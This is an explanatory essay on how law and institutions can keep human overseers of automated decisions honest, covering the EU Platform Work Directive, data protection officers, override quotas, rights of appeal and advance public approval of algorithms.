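A ministry that can drop a review company for finding too many mistakes can also dismiss an employee for it. Most overseers are employees, so lawmakers who want honest oversight might start by banning such dismissals. The European Union has done this for one kind of business, platforms that organise work such as food delivery and taxi driving through an app. Their software often assigns jobs, sets pay and suspends accounts.

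### A shield against dismissal

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee the decisions their automated systems take or support. Under Article 10(2), these overseers must have the "competence, training and authority" they need for the work, "including for overriding automated decisions". They must also have "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" for doing their job. Article 26 of the AI Act also requires competence, training and authority, but provides no similar protection.

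The words "other adverse treatment" matter because an employer who can't dismiss a troublesome reviewer can still assign them bad shifts or block a promotion, as Lipsky's managers could.

However, the protection covers only people whom the platform puts in charge of "oversight and evaluation". Article 10(5) requires a human to make every decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and Article 11 gives workers a contact person who can explain decisions, but neither provision repeats the protection. A platform could argue that someone whose job is to decide on suspensions is an ordinary decision-maker, not an overseer, and a court would have to settle the point.

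Overseers may also struggle to prove why they lost their job. If a platform drops a driver who has used the rights in the directive, the driver only has to establish facts that suggest retaliation, and the platform must then usually prove that it had another reason. The directive does not extend this rule to overseers. If a manager thought an overseer had reinstated too many drivers, and the platform then let the overseer's contract lapse, the overseer would have to rely on ordinary national employment law.

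Most overseers on platforms can't use the protection yet. A directive generally binds private companies only once a country has written it into national law, and countries had until 2 December 2026 to do that. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, reported that 23 of the 27 member states missed it. Haász (2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden have carried out parts of the directive. Poland, where Uber's risk team reviewed drivers suspected of fraud, is not among the four.

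*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft law by the day before the deadline. The EU's court can fine governments that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for delays in implementing a directive that protects whistle-blowers.

### The example of data protection officers

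The EU has much longer experience with another protected role, the data protection officer. The GDPR requires public bodies, and companies whose main business involves large-scale monitoring or sensitive data, to appoint one. The officer advises the organisation on data protection law and checks whether it complies. Article 38(3) forbids the organisation to instruct the officer on how to do this work, or to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer also reports directly to top management.

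The Platform Work Directive protects overseers from punishment, but it doesn't forbid managers from instructing them and gives them no right to report directly to top management. For example, a platform could tell its overseers to reinstate drivers only in "exceptional" cases, though a court might decide that this took away the authority Article 10 requires.

Countries can give data protection officers more protection than the GDPR does, according to the legal summary *CJEU, judgment of 22 June 2022, C-534/20, Leistritz*. The case concerned a German law under which an organisation can end an officer's employment only for good cause. In a later judgment, the CJEU (2023) quoted the German rule for public bodies, which continues this protection for a year after the officer leaves the role. An employer therefore can't retaliate by appointing a new officer and sacking the old one a month later.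 Overseers would need a similar rule if their agency rotated them to keep them fresh.

Even strong protection does not cover poor work. *The most iconic DPA decisions on DPOs* (2023), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a French company that dismissed its data protection officer for, among other things, failing to respond to requests and taking leave without notice. The French regulator ruled the dismissal lawful. This is sensible, because otherwise nobody could remove an idle officer. But it also gives an employer who dislikes an officer's objections a reason to start recording missed deadlines as grounds for dismissal.

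In 2023, twenty-five data protection authorities examined how data protection officers fare in practice. Their joint report, the EDPB's *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), drew on 17,490 survey responses and found risks of conflicts of interest and a shortage of resources. In Belgium, 61 per cent of public-sector respondents considered the officer's resources insufficient, compared with 33 per cent in the private sector. The survey may understate these problems, since organisations submitted 15,108 of the responses and officers only 2,382.

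An organisation can therefore make a protected officer ineffective without punishing them, by giving them two other jobs and no budget. An agency can do the same to a protected overseer by assigning two hundred files a week. The EDPB suggests that officers and organisations write down the officer's duties and working conditions in an "engagement letter", and that officers should be able to collect evidence of interference. An overseer's letter could set a maximum number of files per day, which an inspector could check. The survey did not measure whether protected officers object to their employers' plans more often than unprotected ones would.

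### Why protection gives nobody a reason to look

Consider again the invented benefits office where auditors checked payments closely and only 5 per cent of wrongful refusals came to light. An overseer there had to be 93 per cent sure that the AI was wrong before it was worth overriding a refusal. Suppose a new law removes all blame for wrongful overrides. The overseer now compares only the paperwork, k, with the risk of blame for approving a mistake, so the threshold becomes

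k / (d1·B) = 2 / (0.05 × 100) = 40 per cent

This is a big improvement for a claimant whose file the overseer has already read and found suspicious. But the law gives the overseer no new reason to read the file. A check benefits the overseer by preventing blame for a wrongful approval, and the law has not changed that blame. If the AI is wrong in one case in ten, a thorough check is worth at most three minutes of the overseer's time, both before and after the law.

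A broader law that protected overseers "when they do their job" would do harm. Approving files is part of the job too, so a judge might read the law as covering careless approvals. If overseers faced no blame for wrongly approving or wrongly overriding, a selfish one would never override anything, because overriding takes twenty minutes and approving takes none. The law should protect overseers who disagree with the machine's output in good faith, and let employers discipline those who approve files without opening them. To tell the two apart, a court would need records of what the overseer looked at.

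### Six ways to build in distrust

Laux, who co-wrote the study of automation bias in the AI Act, has proposed a broader set of safeguards, based on the idea that citizens can reasonably trust a democracy because elections, courts and separate powers are designed to guard against officials who may be incompetent or self-serving. Laux wants to apply the same "institutionalised distrust" to human overseers, mainly in public bodies, and proposes six principles, condensed from twelve that the sociologist Piotr Sztompka identified in democracies.

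| Principle | What it requires | Incentive problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Agencies give reasons for their form of oversight and test whether it works | An agency may appoint overseers for show |
| Periodical mandates | Outside auditors serve for a limited time | Auditors may go easy on a client to win the next contract |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide together | One biased or corrupt overseer may settle a case alone |
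| Limited competence | No oversight body holds all the power | A body that nobody checks may abuse or expand its powers |
| Justiciability and accountability | Affected people can appeal or go to court | Overseers may lose nothing when they wrong someone |
| Transparency | Agencies publish how oversight works and how well overseers perform | A human may take part in name only |

"Competence" in the fourth principle means legal power, not skill. Laux expects all six principles to improve overseers' incentives but is less sure that they will improve overseers' ability. Some of the principles also conflict with each other.

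Rotation removes auditors just as they have learned a system's quirks, which makes it harder to justify their role on the basis of expertise. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of skill. Rotation is also weak on its own, as Gujarat's false audit reports showed.

Collective decisions help most when people judge independently. If three reviewers are each right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. Laux thinks the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match improves accuracy less, because two opinions are too few to combine usefully. The gain from a third reviewer also shrinks if all three see the software's answer first and lean towards it. Each reviewer may also leave the careful reading to the others, especially if they share the blame for a mistake.

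Laux favours several skilled oversight bodies that can check one another, so that no single body has too much power, and thinks a competitive market might work. The effect of competition depends largely on what the bodies compete for, since Gujarat's auditors competed on leniency. Limiting a body's powers can also be hard to justify when it means moving decisions from a skilled body to a less skilled one.

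Laux raises the possibility of making overseers legally liable, as doctors already are, when they fail through negligence or on purpose. But if courts judged overseers as the mock jurors judged doctors, overseers might favour the software's answer to avoid liability.

An agency that published exactly how it plants errors to test its reviewers would help them recognise those errors. It would do better to publish the test results and keep the method secret.

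Laux derived the principles from theory and recommends testing them on particular AI systems. Four of the principles mainly involve officials checking other officials. Only accountability gives affected people a direct say, and transparency helps them use it.

### Giving affected people a hold over the overseer

People can't complain about a decision unless they know it was made and why. The European Union acknowledged in the directive's preamble that platform workers often don't know the reasons for automated decisions and can't contest them. Platforms must now tell workers about these systems by their first working day, including the main factors the systems use and the grounds for closing an account. If a platform suspends someone, it must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

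In the invented benefits office, these rights could achieve what protection from dismissal did not. If notice and written reasons led more people to challenge wrongful refusals, so that 20 per cent came to light instead of 5, the overseer's threshold for overriding would fall from 93 to 70 per cent, and a check would be worth 18 minutes of the overseer's time instead of three. This works only if a successful challenge has consequences for the overseer who approved the refusal. If the agency pays the claimant without telling the overseer, the threshold and the time worth spending on a check stay the same.

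If claimants received notice and overseers were fully protected from blame for overrides, the threshold for overriding would fall to 10 per cent, and overseers would approve many claims that the software had correctly refused. An agency that makes it easier for claimants to complain should therefore still hold overseers responsible for careless overrides.

Under the directive, a platform must correct a decision that infringes a worker's rights within two weeks of making it, but it has two weeks from receiving a request for review to answer it. A driver who requests a review on the tenth day might therefore wait until the twenty-fourth for an answer, ten days after the deadline for correction. The platform that made the decision also conducts the review, so a driver who wants an outside opinion needs the impartial dispute resolution that each country must provide.

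Some people will be afraid to complain. Simet and Bacciarelli, who work for Human Rights Watch, report that drivers in about a dozen countries accepted unsafe rides because they feared refusing would lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. The directive forbids platforms to retaliate against workers who complain, which may reassure some of them. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that many deactivations would be overturned on review.

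Complaints can also cost the employer money. *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically without properly informing them or providing adequate human review. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers, and Uber said it would appeal. The case covered 2018 to 2022, so the fine came much too late to help a driver who needed to work the day after being deactivated. But a fine that large gives a platform a reason to employ reviewers who examine decisions properly, and the directive allows fines up to the same legal maximum for breaches of its own oversight rules.

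### Representatives who can see the pattern

Workers' representatives can notice problems that a single driver or reviewer can't. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. A reviewer looking at one rider's record would have seen only a missed shift. The Platform Work Directive gives workers' representatives a role in evaluating automated decisions at least every two years. They can also bring in an expert they choose when the platform plans to introduce or substantially change a system, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert.

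These representatives can influence the system, but they can't choose or remove its overseers. A stronger law could give them a say. For example, a benefits agency might let advice charities nominate half of the panel that decides whether to renew each reviewer's appointment. Reviewers who ignored claimants would then risk not being reappointed.

If claimants' nominees held all the seats, reviewers would have a reason to approve every claim, including dishonest ones. Elected bail judges became harsher just before a vote, which shows how strongly voters can affect decisions. Representatives can also neglect some of the people they speak for. An association of established drivers, for example, might not fight hard for a newcomer who competes with its members for rides.

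### How reviewers could fill an override quota

An agency could also publish its override rate, the share of recommendations that its overseers change, and its reversal rate, the share of final decisions that someone later overturns. Claimants, journalists and legislators could then see whether human review had any effect. Green recommends that agencies track overrides and look for racial disparities in them.

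Setting a target for how often overseers disagree with an algorithm causes problems. Green points out that several official guidance documents treat a decision as solely automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. An agency that wants to avoid the rules on automated decisions therefore has a reason to make its overseers disagree sometimes, and the simplest way is to set a quota.

Suppose an AI recommends refusing 1,000 claims and is wrong about 20 of them. The agency tells its reviewer to override 5 per cent, or 50 recommendations.

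| Reviewer | Published override rate | Wrongful refusals corrected | Sound refusals overturned | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Perfect, ignores the quota | 2% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect, fills the quota | 5% | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Picks files at random | 5% | 1 | 49 | 68 |

The best reviewer in the table misses the quota, while the one who picks files at random meets it but leaves more than three times as many wrong decisions as the AI would have made alone. If the two kinds of mistake are equally serious, even a perfect reviewer who obeys the quota does more harm than good. A more accurate AI would make this worse, because reviewers would have to overturn more sound decisions to reach 5 per cent.

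Reviewers could also fill the quota by changing a payment by a few pence, or by turning approvals into refusals, which would count as overrides unless the agency recorded the direction of each change. The agency could cheat too, by setting the software to refuse some obviously valid claims so that staff could overturn them and the rate of human intervention would look healthy to the public.

A reversal rate is harder to fake, but it depends on who appeals, as in the figures for health insurers. An agency could publish more useful figures by having an outsider recheck a random sample of acceptances and overrides. It might then report that overseers changed 3 per cent of refusals into payments and 1 per cent of payments into refusals, and that the outsider agreed with nine-tenths of the first group of changes and half of the second. A claimant would learn much more from those figures than from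 a single override rate of 2 per cent.

### Green's proposal to decide before the software arrives

All these measures still depend on an overseer catching mistakes in individual cases. Green would put the main safeguard earlier, through "institutional oversight". An agency would have to justify an algorithm in a written report and get approval from the public or an elected body before using it in a high-stakes decision.

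The report must justify using the algorithm in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the justification depends on how much human discretion the decision requires and whether tests show that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
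| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly humans, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | Humans only |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly humans, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If humans and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green assumes that human oversight doesn't work until an agency shows that it does. Green suggests that the agency begin with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, to find out where people go wrong and what helps. It would then run experiments with the caseworkers or judges who would use the system, and go ahead only if they could do the planned oversight.

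Green cites a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as an example of public approval. City departments need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology. They must publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, which the council discusses at an open meeting before voting. American state and federal agencies could follow the procedure they already use for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they responded.

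This would change the incentives of the people who buy the software. A police chief who had shown the council evidence that detectives could catch false matches would find it harder to blame a detective for missing one.

The experiments might still overstate how well the agency's oversight works, because participants know they are being measured. A caseworker who catches 80 per cent of the mistakes in a two-hour trial may catch far fewer on an ordinary Friday afternoon. Green would require agencies to keep monitoring after they adopt a system, partly because how officials use an algorithm can change over time.

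Public approval also protects affected people only if the public cares about them. Residents of Cambridge who dislike a new camera can vote against the councillors who approved it. Many of the migrants whose cases the Home Office sorts with software can't vote in Britain. Voters who worry about benefit fraud might have approved Michigan's MIDAS if its promoters had promised it would catch cheats. Green's bans would protect unpopular groups from the worst systems, but people would have to agree on the bans first.

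Waiting can also do harm, because the old way of deciding continues until the council votes, and it may be worse than the new one. In Dakar, rich owners would have kept benefiting from the officials' low valuations during each year of public consultation.

### What nobody can foresee in advance

Critics of approval in advance can object that it judges how a system treats categories of people and so can miss an injustice to one person. Suppose a council approves a benefits algorithm that was right about 99 per cent of past refusals. A claimant whose employer had been in financial trouble then receives three months of unpaid wages in a single month, and the software treats her as well paid. The council could not have known about her, and the algorithm's past accuracy does not help her. She needs someone who can listen to her explanation and change the decision.

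Green largely accepts this. He defends discretion for cases that are hard to classify in advance and would leave those decisions mainly or entirely to humans. The objection is stronger for decisions that look routine. Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse when a trustworthy algorithm applies a clear rule. But even a clear rule on income will sometimes apply to someone whose situation its drafters did not foresee.

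An agency could approve the system in advance and reserve human review for people who ask for it. Suppose the algorithm refuses 100,000 claims a year, 1,000 of them wrongly, and the agency's reviewers perform like the average one in an earlier example, overturning 60 per cent of wrongful refusals but also 10 per cent of sound ones. If they reviewed every refusal, they would correct 600 mistakes and make 9,900 new ones. If they reviewed only 1,000 appeals, 300 of them from people wrongly refused, they would correct 180 mistakes and make 70 new ones.

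The same reviewers do harm in the first arrangement and good in the second because people who appeal are much more likely to have a real grievance. They also bring information the software never had, such as a letter from an employer. This argument for second-degree oversight applies where the software is already very accurate, not to a system as unreliable as MIDAS.

Review on request doesn't help people who never appeal. In the example, the software wrongly refused 700 such people, who may include those too ill, frightened or busy to fill in a form. Clear notice would lead some of them to appeal. Random checks of unchallenged refusals would find a few more and let the agency estimate how many it was missing.

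The council can also use individual reviews to correct its original approval. If ten claimants in a year win their appeals because the software misread back pay, the fault lies in the system, and later claimants should not have to appeal over the same mistake. The council could require the agency to report such repeated mistakes as a condition of approval, and withdraw approval if the agency failed to fix them. Reviewers would then have to record why they overturned each refusal, and they would need protection from managers who would prefer to hide the mistakes from the council.
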